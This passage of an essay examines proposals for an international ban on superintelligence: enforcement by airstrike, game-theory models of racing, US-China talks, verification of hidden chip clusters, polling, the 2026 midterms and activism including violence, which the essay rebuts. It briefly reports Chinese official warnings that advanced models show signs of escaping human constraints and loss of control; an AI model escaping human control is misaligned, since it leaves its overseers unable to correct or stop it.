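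Yudkowsky had made the same demand more bluntly in Time magazine in March 2023. He wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes or for terrorism. Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither, and that he wanted governments to enforce a treaty with conventional weapons and to announce this beforehand so that no country misjudged their resolve.

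That explanation answers the accusation but leaves the danger of war, because a nuclear-armed country might not accept an airstrike as law enforcement. Suppose enforcement added a 1% chance of a war that killed two billion people, which amounts to 20 million expected deaths. If we count only people alive today, the ban would have to cut the risk of extinction by about a quarter of a percentage point to prevent as many. The added risk of war would therefore be worth taking for someone who thinks a ban would remove a 10% risk of extinction, but not for someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1%.

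The attacker might also be wrong. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a less encouraging precedent, because the weapons used to justify it turned out not to exist. Mistakes could be common with AI, because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. A council would review each attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

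### When a halt serves each state's interest

Many critics think states would never sign a ban, because each would do better by racing, whatever its rival did. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to argue that whether racing is the better choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, is a co-author.

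In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the advantage of winning. Both score −C if the winner loses control of its superintelligence. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, while a winner that paused has none. If both make the same choice, the stronger state wins with probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

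Here Δ is a state's lead over its rival, and σ is the uncertainty about which of them will win the race. A state that races while its rival pauses adds the equivalent of 0.15 to its lead.

Suppose the two states are equally strong, so Δ is 0, and set σ at 0.1 and W at 1, so that the loser gets nothing. Each state wins half the time if both do the same. If only one races, it wins 82% of the time. One state's average scores are then:

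| Cost of catastrophe, C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Do the same as the rival |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

C is how bad catastrophe would be relative to how good winning would be, with both measured against losing the race. When C is 1, both states race even though both would be better off pausing. Once C reaches about 1.6, neither has a reason to break a mutual pause. Once it reaches about 8.9, each does best to pause even if the other races. Most people would probably put C for extinction well above 8.9.

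When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, whether a state should pause depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause too. If C is 5, the state should pause if it sees at least a 20% chance that its rival will. If C is 2, that chance must be about 79%. Good inspections could provide that confidence, so they matter most when leaders are only moderately afraid.

Leaders also have to believe that racing is dangerous. If they thought it carried a 1% risk instead of 15%, but gave the same boost in speed, C would have to reach about 38 for a mutual pause to hold and about 171 for a state to pause alone. So the dispute over the likelihood of extinction affects whether states would join, as well as whether they should.

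A race between unequal states is harder to stop. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states made the same choice, the weaker state would break a mutual pause unless C was at least 3.6. For C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader would pause and the weaker state would race to overtake it. A mutual pause is easier to keep when victory is less valuable. If W fell to 0.7, equally strong states would keep one once C passed about 0.8.

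The model may make pausing look better than it is. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. But under a real ban nobody would win, and research might never find a safe method. The model also has only two states, and each chooses just once.

### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a much gloomier conclusion. Tan considers the end of a race to artificial general intelligence, when either state could launch its system. The launch costs I. With probability π it works and brings a prize worth V, of which the slower state gets a share S. Otherwise each state suffers a disaster that costs it D. The average payoffs are:

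First to launch: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. A state prefers to launch first whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), no matter how bad the disaster would be. But launching is worthwhile in itself only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the gap between these two values the suicide region.

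For example, suppose a state spends 1 to launch, and the launch has an 85% chance of working. If it works, the state that launched gains 10 and its rival gets nothing. If it fails, each state loses 100 in the resulting disaster. Launching first brings an average of −7.5, and letting the rival launch brings −15. Both states therefore hurry to launch, even though each expects a loss. If each state lost 1,000 in a disaster, the averages would be −142.5 and −150, and launching first would still be better by 7.5.

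This result depends on the assumption that if one state holds back, the other will launch. The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither launches, in which case both would get 0, much better than −7.5. Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds its fire can preserve the peace. A working treaty would make AI more like that standoff.

The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Roussel and colleagues' model too, a state that stops alone achieves little, cutting the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12% when the states are equally strong. Mutual restraint changes the result, but each state has to believe that it will last. Tan agrees that reliable monitoring would let a leader take its time while its rival was far behind. But when both were nearly ready, the same monitoring could make them rush, because a state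 that saw it was about to lose might launch an unsafe system.

Tan proposes sharing the prize. In the example, the slower state would have to get about 48% of it for both states to wait to launch until the benefits to both outweighed the danger to both. Tan also finds that fear can make the race worse, because a state that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has more reason to launch first as the potential disaster gets larger. Many people at AI companies give much the same reason for their own work.

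### What China and the United States have agreed

China's official language has moved closer to the prohibitionists'. In September, the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers were warning about. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China issued a new AI safety framework that month, which warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

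Talks between the United States and China have produced much less than a treaty. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping urged that AI remain "under human control" while Trump resisted restrictions (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The American trade representative said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

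Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

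Scher and colleagues also describe how governments could build up to their treaty in stages. The first two stages include joint declarations on responsible use and secure lines between officials, so the Trump–Xi agreements resemble small parts of these stages. Later stages add limits on training and inspections to check compliance. Neither government has announced that it would accept these limits or inspections.

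China's warnings are evidence that some of its officials fear losing control of AI, but they don't show that China would admit American inspectors. China also has an ordinary strategic reason to want an agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their treaty, which would suit China because it is behind. An offer to open Chinese data centres to inspection would be much better evidence of China's intentions than more warnings.

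In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, an interview with 张 (2026), AI Safety Connect co-founder Nicolas Miailhe similarly said that if either country refuses to accept limits, others will have little reason to slow down alone. He would begin with shared monitoring of safety incidents and common limits on loss of control and malicious use.

Roussel and colleagues think rising concern is making a moratorium more plausible, but some of their evidence is out of date. They cite Joe Biden's order on AI safety, which Donald Trump has since revoked.

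A ban would also depend on other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by the United States and China alone would gain perhaps a couple of years. To attract other countries, they propose letting only members buy AI chips. That could work while production remains concentrated in Taiwan, where most AI chips are made. Taiwan has not joined the main nuclear treaty but accepts its inspections under a separate arrangement, and they suggest something similar for AI.

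### AI that does the research

More efficient algorithms are a serious threat to any limit on computing power. The draft's answer, a ban on the research that produces them, assumes that people do most of that research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so people could safely keep using them. They warned that once AI could do much of the research, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training.

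Judging by METR's estimates, that point has probably arrived or is close. A treaty signed now would have to stop people from using the leading models for AI research, or take those models out of service. Policing their use would mean inspecting what users ask for, which is more intrusive than counting chips. Withdrawing the models would deprive people of tools they rely on. For models that anyone can download, even withdrawal might be impossible. A list of a few hundred crucial researchers would also help less if thousands of copies of a model could do similar work.

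### Secret projects

A very large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of about 10,000 H100 chips, but are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

By their figures for training speed, 1,000 H100s could pass the treaty's ceiling in about 12 days and reach 10²⁵ operations, roughly half of what GPT-4 took, in about four months. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would need far more, but a government could break the rules with a cluster that its rival might not find. Sales records would help to trace missing chips. A secret project would also need skilled people, some of whom might be afraid of what they were building, and the treaty would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

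The draft's rules for surprise inspections are weaker. The governing council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft relies on each country's spies to make up for this, but what they find may be too secret to share. A better rule would let an inspection go ahead unless a large majority of members objected, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, though both countries may be unwilling to give up their vetoes.

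### Powers that outlast the emergency

A ban could also give governments dangerous powers. New Humanist warned in late 2025 that laws passed in a panic outlast it, and that frightened experts might dismiss public debate, judicial review and expiry dates as luxuries. The investor Peter Thiel called a 2024 proposal to monitor computing power worldwide a blueprint for totalitarianism. Thiel has invested in AI companies, but the researchers who made the proposal had themselves warned that such a system could entrench authoritarian regimes. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) thinks existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI's threats, because AI is a tool with separate uses in fields such as medicine and national security.

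In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that governments already ban chemical weapons and that nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They argue that a ban now would barely affect ordinary people because frontier AI needs so many specialised chips, but that a ban would have to be far more intrusive if research continued until a laptop was enough. Scher and colleagues add that without a ban, one to ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in history.

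The comparison with chemical weapons understates what the draft treaty would do. The treaty would forbid people to teach or publish some kinds of computer science, and foreign officials would question scientists about their work. All members could attend a conference every three years to review the treaty, but only the United States and China could change it, by agreement with each other.

An expiry date would reduce the danger of permanent emergency powers, but it would also let one country end the ban by refusing to renew it. Governments could instead keep the limit on training indefinitely, but let the powers to question researchers and monitor their jobs lapse unless each country's legislature renewed them.

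### Nuclear weapons, poison gas and the ozone layer

Supporters of a ban often point to treaties that restrained other dangerous technologies. Those treaties have mixed records.

| Treaty | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | 191 parties, inspectors at more than 700 facilities and probably fewer nuclear states | India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built weapons; North Korea left and did the same |
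| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | Members declared 97 production sites and have destroyed most of them under inspection | Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, agreed in 1987 | Every country joined, and production of the main harmful chemicals nearly ended | Factories, many of them in eastern China, illegally made one of these chemicals in the 2010s |

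The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for a ban on advanced AI, because it controls a scarce material with both peaceful and military uses. But it allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons, and several more have acquired them since. The world has survived those failures, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it would not survive even one failure of an AI treaty. A record as good as the nuclear treaty's would therefore not be enough.

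Chemical weapons were easier to give up because the great powers had found them of limited military use. Many leaders expect superintelligence to decide who dominates the world, so they would be giving up much more.

The ozone agreement worked partly because industry could switch to other chemicals, and because scientists could detect cheating by measuring the traces it left in the air. Specialised AI might replace some of what superintelligence would offer, such as help with designing drugs, but a secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

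Treaties without inspections have done worse. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. American and Soviet inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years of the START I treaty, under which each side removed more than 4,000 nuclear warheads from service. The two countries were bitter rivals for most of the nine years they spent negotiating it, so even rivals can verify a treaty, but only if inspectors have something to count.

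The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because countries could not reliably detect them. An AI treaty could start with similar caution, covering only the largest data centres, which are hard to hide, and extending to smaller ones as inspection improved. The treaty would miss some dangerous work at first, but countries would be less likely to accuse one another of cheating that nobody could prove.

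### A trial of verification

Experiments could settle part of this argument before anyone signs a treaty. One team could hide 1,000 chips while another tried to find them using satellite images, electricity records and sales data. Operators of a working data centre could hide a forbidden training run among ordinary jobs while inspectors tried to detect it without seeing customers' confidential data. The organisers would need to count false alarms as well as missed violations, since a false alarm could lead to an airstrike.

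Inspectors would need to find the 1,000 chips in less than four months, because the cheats could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in that time. Success against small clusters would weaken the claim that a ban is unenforceable, while repeated failure would suggest that a ban might restrain only honest countries.

Chips that reliably report on their own use, even if a government tampers with them, could also help. A 2024 estimate was that they would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. Until such chips exist, inspectors would have to be on site or existing chips would have to stay off.

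Only governments can run the political half of the trial, in which the United States and China would each let the other's inspectors into one large data centre. If they refused even that, a treaty covering every data centre would not be possible. International pacing would also be difficult, because Amodei's plan relies on democratic countries being able to check that authoritarian ones comply.

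## How the fear moves voters, parties and activists

A ban on superintelligence would need politicians willing to pass it and voters willing to accept its drawbacks. By autumn 2026 most Americans were telling pollsters that AI might threaten human survival. But people can fear a catastrophe for years without letting it decide their vote. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, more than half agreed that humanity was doomed because of climate change. Yet green parties have stayed small in most of those countries.

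### What the autumn polls asked

At least four national polls asked Americans about AI in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's warning of 8 September. The London polling firm Public First ran the first for Politico, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives its main results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) followed on 18 September. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on an AP-NORC Center poll about the speed of development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) produced the most alarming headline.

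| Poll | When, and how many adults | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September; 2,064 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Whether to slow AI development or stop it | More people would slow it than stop it |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 | The speed of AI development in the United States | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
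| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

The Politico figures add up to 63% who saw at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. These figures don't show what probability people had in mind. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably call that moderate, significant or small.

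Quinnipiac's 73% comes from a question that is easy to agree with, because a danger that "could potentially" threaten survival doesn't have to be likely. Harsher wording produces lower numbers. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about any technology ending the human race, the figure was 41%.

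The choice of answers affects results even more when pollsters ask what to do. When Politico gave people two options, 48% said AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% of respondents would stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% would slow down. Many people who prefer a pause to continuing apparently prefer something in between. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition, found that just under two-thirds of Americans favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. A campaigner could therefore accurately cite a poll in which most Americans want a halt, and an opponent could cite one in which fewer than a third do.

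Support for milder rules depends much less on wording. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, reports in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that voters chose mandatory standards over every alternative it offered in June. Public opinion on these questions is closer to Dario Amodei's position than to MIRI's.

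### Jobs, misuse and electricity bills

Most people who worry about extinction by AI also worry about other things it might do, often more. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. In YouGov's March survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, about twice as many as feared that a technology would end the human race.

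In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Concern about "human control" could cover anything from an escaped superintelligence to automated loan denials. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, who mentioned the film *Terminator* but said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

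McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that young adults are growing more concerned about AI and that jobs are a main reason. In May, about half of Americans told YouGov (2026) they were very or somewhat worried about AI's effect on the jobs they and their families depend on.

Data centres provoke the most organised opposition. Texas Scorecard (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, 65% opposed building one in their community. It lists electricity costs and water use as the leading reasons. In a poll in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the most common answer for people's biggest concern as AI improves was higher electricity costs (29%), followed by blackouts (24%) and lost jobs (21%).

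Opposition to data centres turns into votes more easily than fear of superintelligence does, even among people who think that larger danger is real. This is probably because residents can object to a data centre at a local council meeting, the council can refuse planning permission, and residents may see the result on their next electricity bill. People who fear superintelligence have no comparable place to object, and would never find out whether a vote had helped to prevent it.

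Pollsters at The Argument, an American magazine, have discussed what might make AI's risks matter more to voters. One of them, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, worried that it would take a crisis. His colleague Lakshya Jain compared the issue to abortion, where polls did not show how much overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. For people who think the first serious AI failure will cause human extinction, such a crisis would come too late to change votes.

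### Before and after the September warnings

It is hard to tell whether the warnings changed opinion, because few pollsters repeat the same question. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare.

The best before-and-after comparison shows almost no change. Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% said more harm, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53% did. Opinion had soured before Coxon resigned, and the largest panic about extinction so far did not make people more pessimistic about AI's effect on their daily lives. But the question did not cover extinction, so people may have become more afraid of it without changing their answer.

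The share of people who think AI is developing too fast may have risen slightly, from 59% of voters in a January Fox News poll to 64% of adults in a September AP-NORC poll. The five-point gap could easily come from the differences in pollster and population.

YouGov's question about the end of the human race has the longest record. The share of people concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November. A late 2024 survey with almost the same wording found 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* The fear faded after the excitement of 2023, which suggests that the fear recorded in September could fade too.

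The fear has since returned, mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. The comparison spans three years, so it can't isolate the effect of September. Democrats are also more worried than Republicans about AI's risks in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called those risks very serious in a poll of 18–21 September.

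As recently as October 2025, a Clearer Thinking study comparing 16 worries about AI found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. If the fear is now becoming a Democratic one, campaigners will win over Democrats more easily but will find it harder to pass anything that needs support from both parties.

### Why a correlation is not enough

People who fear extinction are probably more likely to support a ban, but the fear may not cause that support. Some people may already want to restrain technology companies, and therefore be more willing to believe that the companies' products are deadly. Or something else, such as distrust of the industry, may cause both the fear and the support.

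Voters who fear extinction can be more likely to support a ban on advanced AI even if the fear has no effect on their support. Suppose half of 1,000 voters distrust AI companies. In that half, 80% fear extinction and 80% want a ban. In the other half, 20% fear extinction and 20% want a ban. Suppose also that, within each half, frightened voters are no more likely than calm ones to want the ban. Of the 500 frightened voters, 400 are distrustful and 100 are trusting, so 320 plus 20 want a ban, or 68%. Of the 500 calm voters, 160 do, or 32%. A pollster would find that frightened voters were more than twice as likely to support a ban, but a campaign that frightened more people would not increase support, because the fear has no effect in this example.

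In surveys, fear of AI can correlate with behaviour without causing it. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Fear of extinction clearly did not lead the frequent users to AI tools. They may have been younger or have read more about AI.

In the Politico poll, at least 15% of respondents also saw at least a moderate risk but did not choose a pause, since 63% saw that risk and 48% wanted a pause. Among Trump voters the minimum is 16%, because 60% saw the risk and 44% wanted a pause. The true shares are higher if some people who wanted a pause did not see at least a moderate risk.

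Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi randomly assigned people to read headlines about extinction, which makes it possible to test whether the headlines changed their views. But they measured how people rated AI's dangers, not whether they would support a ban. In message tests by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, messages about nearer dangers, such as damage to mental health, did better. That fits the polls, but concern about mental health may lead people to support rules for chatbots and not for superintelligence.

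The AI Policy Institute's June poll is sometimes useful to campaigners, but it does not establish which argument for a policy works. Its questionnaire describes a policy and then gives arguments from its supporters. Pollsters would instead have to show different arguments for the same policy to randomly chosen groups. In a good test, they would compare extinction, jobs and electricity costs as reasons to support one specific bill, and include a group that saw no argument. They would also ask people to do something that takes effort, such as writing to a legislator, and question them again a month later.

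Until someone runs such a test, campaigners can only guess which message would gain them the most support. Talking about extinction may still have helped them in ways a poll of the public would miss. The September warnings moved politicians within days, and a few hundred legislators have more influence over a bill than several million mildly worried voters.

### Sanders, Bannon and the two parties

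On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington. Cappelletti reports that Republicans also attended, including Steve Bannon. The year before, Bannon had signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition, so he and Sanders agree on the central demand. Both also distrust the billionaires who own the AI companies.

Sanders and Bannon disagree about almost everything that would have to follow from their opposition to advanced AI. Sanders is a socialist who wants the public to own part of the industry. In June he proposed a national wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. His ban depends on a new cabinet department and an agreement with China. Bannon is a nationalist who wants to cut China off from American technology, and during Trump's first term he called for the "deconstruction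 of the administrative state". He objects to AI partly because he sees it as a step towards transhumanism, the project of remaking human beings with technology.

An alliance like this is better at blocking laws than at writing them. Its members could all oppose the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, which Bannon fought loudly and the Senate rejected. To pass a ban, they would have to agree on who enforces it and what to offer China.

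Democratic politicians acted quickly after the warnings, mostly to seek safeguards. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland published his own plan. Cappelletti describes both as possible candidates for president in 2028. Roll Call reports that Representative Ro Khanna asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

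Republican leaders are further from their voters on AI. Trump calls the danger a hoax, but 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, Politico found slightly more support for a pause (44%) than for continued development (40%). A Republican who breaks with Trump on AI could therefore find support among the party's voters.

Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. An AP-NORC poll found that 23% of adults trusted Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI.

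### The November elections

AI companies and their investors prepared for the 3 November midterm elections by funding super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. The super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

The two main networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI is another of its largest donors. Public First, an American network that shares its name with Politico's pollster, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to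 a related nonprofit on condition that it does not spend the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's law on the largest AI developers. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also advocated regulation and had campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted it.

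After that the industry became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

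In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews, an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day.

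The network that wanted safeguards had mixed results too. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, lists several of the races:

| Race | What the AI groups did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 8th district | Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama's 2nd district | Public First spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
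| North Carolina's 1st district | Leading the Future helped the Republican Laurie Buckhout in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules, later spent $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future bought an advertisement warning that Sanders and others would regulate AI "for their benefit" | The Republican incumbent, Roger Marshall, lost |

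Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". A simpler explanation for most of them is that Republicans did badly and the AI groups had backed many Republicans. Marques, who had support from the safety side, also lost.

The ballot measures are better evidence, because voters were deciding on AI's infrastructure rather than a party. Opponents of data centres win almost everywhere people vote on them, but the results don't show that voters were thinking about extinction. Someone who wants lower electricity bills would be satisfied if the company built in another state, even though that wouldn't slow the race to superintelligence.

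The change of control will still matter, because from January 2027 Democrats can hold hearings on a ban and bring bills to a vote, which the old majority did not want to do. Trump could veto any bill that passed. Overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and so would require the support of many Republicans, the group whose fear seems to have grown least.

### Lobbying, protest and civil disobedience

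Activists who agree that AI could kill everyone disagree about how to stop it. ControlAI and MIRI mostly try to persuade legislators and officials. PauseAI does this too, and organises demonstrations that it wants to keep lawful and peaceful. Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area, chose nonviolent civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them.

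People who work with legislators think a treaty needs the cooperation of ordinary, cautious politicians, who will not want to be associated with arrested protesters. More than 70 British parliamentarians signed the letter to Andy Burnham, probably more because of patient briefings than street protest. But this method is limited, because a politician can sympathise and sign a letter without doing anything further.

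Protesters want to make the issue hard to ignore. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and others followed outside Google DeepMind's in London. Neither company agreed to stop, but the strikes drew press coverage of people who took the danger seriously enough to go hungry over it.

Civil disobedience also gives activists a chance to argue their case in court. The Stop AI defendants planned to argue necessity, the defence that a person may break a minor law to prevent a much greater harm. In November 2025 an investigator for their public defender handed Altman a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The defence is hard to win because defendants usually have to show that the harm was imminent and that they had no legal alternative.

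In experiments on other movements, the sociologist Robb Willer and his colleagues found that disruptive tactics, such as blocking roads, tend to reduce support for the movement that uses them. In later experiments, they found that a radical faction can increase support for a moderate one by making it look more reasonable. If these findings hold for AI, Stop AI could help ControlAI while harming itself, provided the public can tell the two groups apart.

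### Violence, and the argument that fear permits it

There have been a few serious cases of violence and threats. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a report that a man once involved with Stop AI might want to hurt its employees. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him and warned the police.

In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man whom prosecutors accused of throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document that discussed the danger of extinction from AI and advocated killing the heads of AI companies. PauseAI, whose public online forum he had joined, condemned the attack and said he had no role in the organisation.

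Fear of extinction is not the only motive for violence over AI. The same month, someone who left a note opposing data centres fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported one.

Critics argue that such attacks follow logically from the belief that AI will kill everyone, because almost any act that reduces the danger seems justified if eight billion lives are at stake. An attack that killed one person but cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save about eight lives on average. Hugo de Garis used similar reasoning when he predicted that his Terrans would kill millions to save billions. Some critics add that campaigners who reject violence cannot really believe what they say.

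Activists usually answer that violence would not work. Thousands of people in several countries know how to build advanced AI, and a company can replace an executive within days. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for years that only law, enforced everywhere, could stop superintelligence, and that individual attacks would not help bring about such a law. Attacks would probably make it less likely, because governments would treat the movement as a security threat, companies would become more secretive, and politicians who had been willing to listen would stop doing so.

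This also undermines the arithmetic. A one-in-a-billion reduction in risk is far too small to measure, and an attack that discredited the campaign for a treaty could easily raise the risk by more than that. The attacker would certainly be killing someone, but the attack might either lower or raise the risk.

But someone who opposes violence only because of its consequences might make an exception if they became convinced that one particular attack would succeed. Yudkowsky tried to address this problem in a 2008 essay. He argued that people are very good at inventing noble reasons for harming their rivals, so anyone who concludes that killing would serve the greater good should take that conclusion as a sign that their reasoning has failed. Others argue more simply that killing is wrong even for a good cause, and that it cannot be justified as self-defence when the threat is uncertain and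 legislatures are still debating what to do about it.

Some critics think it seems inconsistent for Yudkowsky to support airstrikes on illegal data centres while condemning attacks by individuals. He distinguishes between a state that enforces a published treaty after giving warnings and a private person who decides alone whom to attack. Most people accept the same distinction between police officers and vigilantes. Someone can therefore support state enforcement and condemn private attacks without contradiction, although this doesn't make an airstrike safe or wise.

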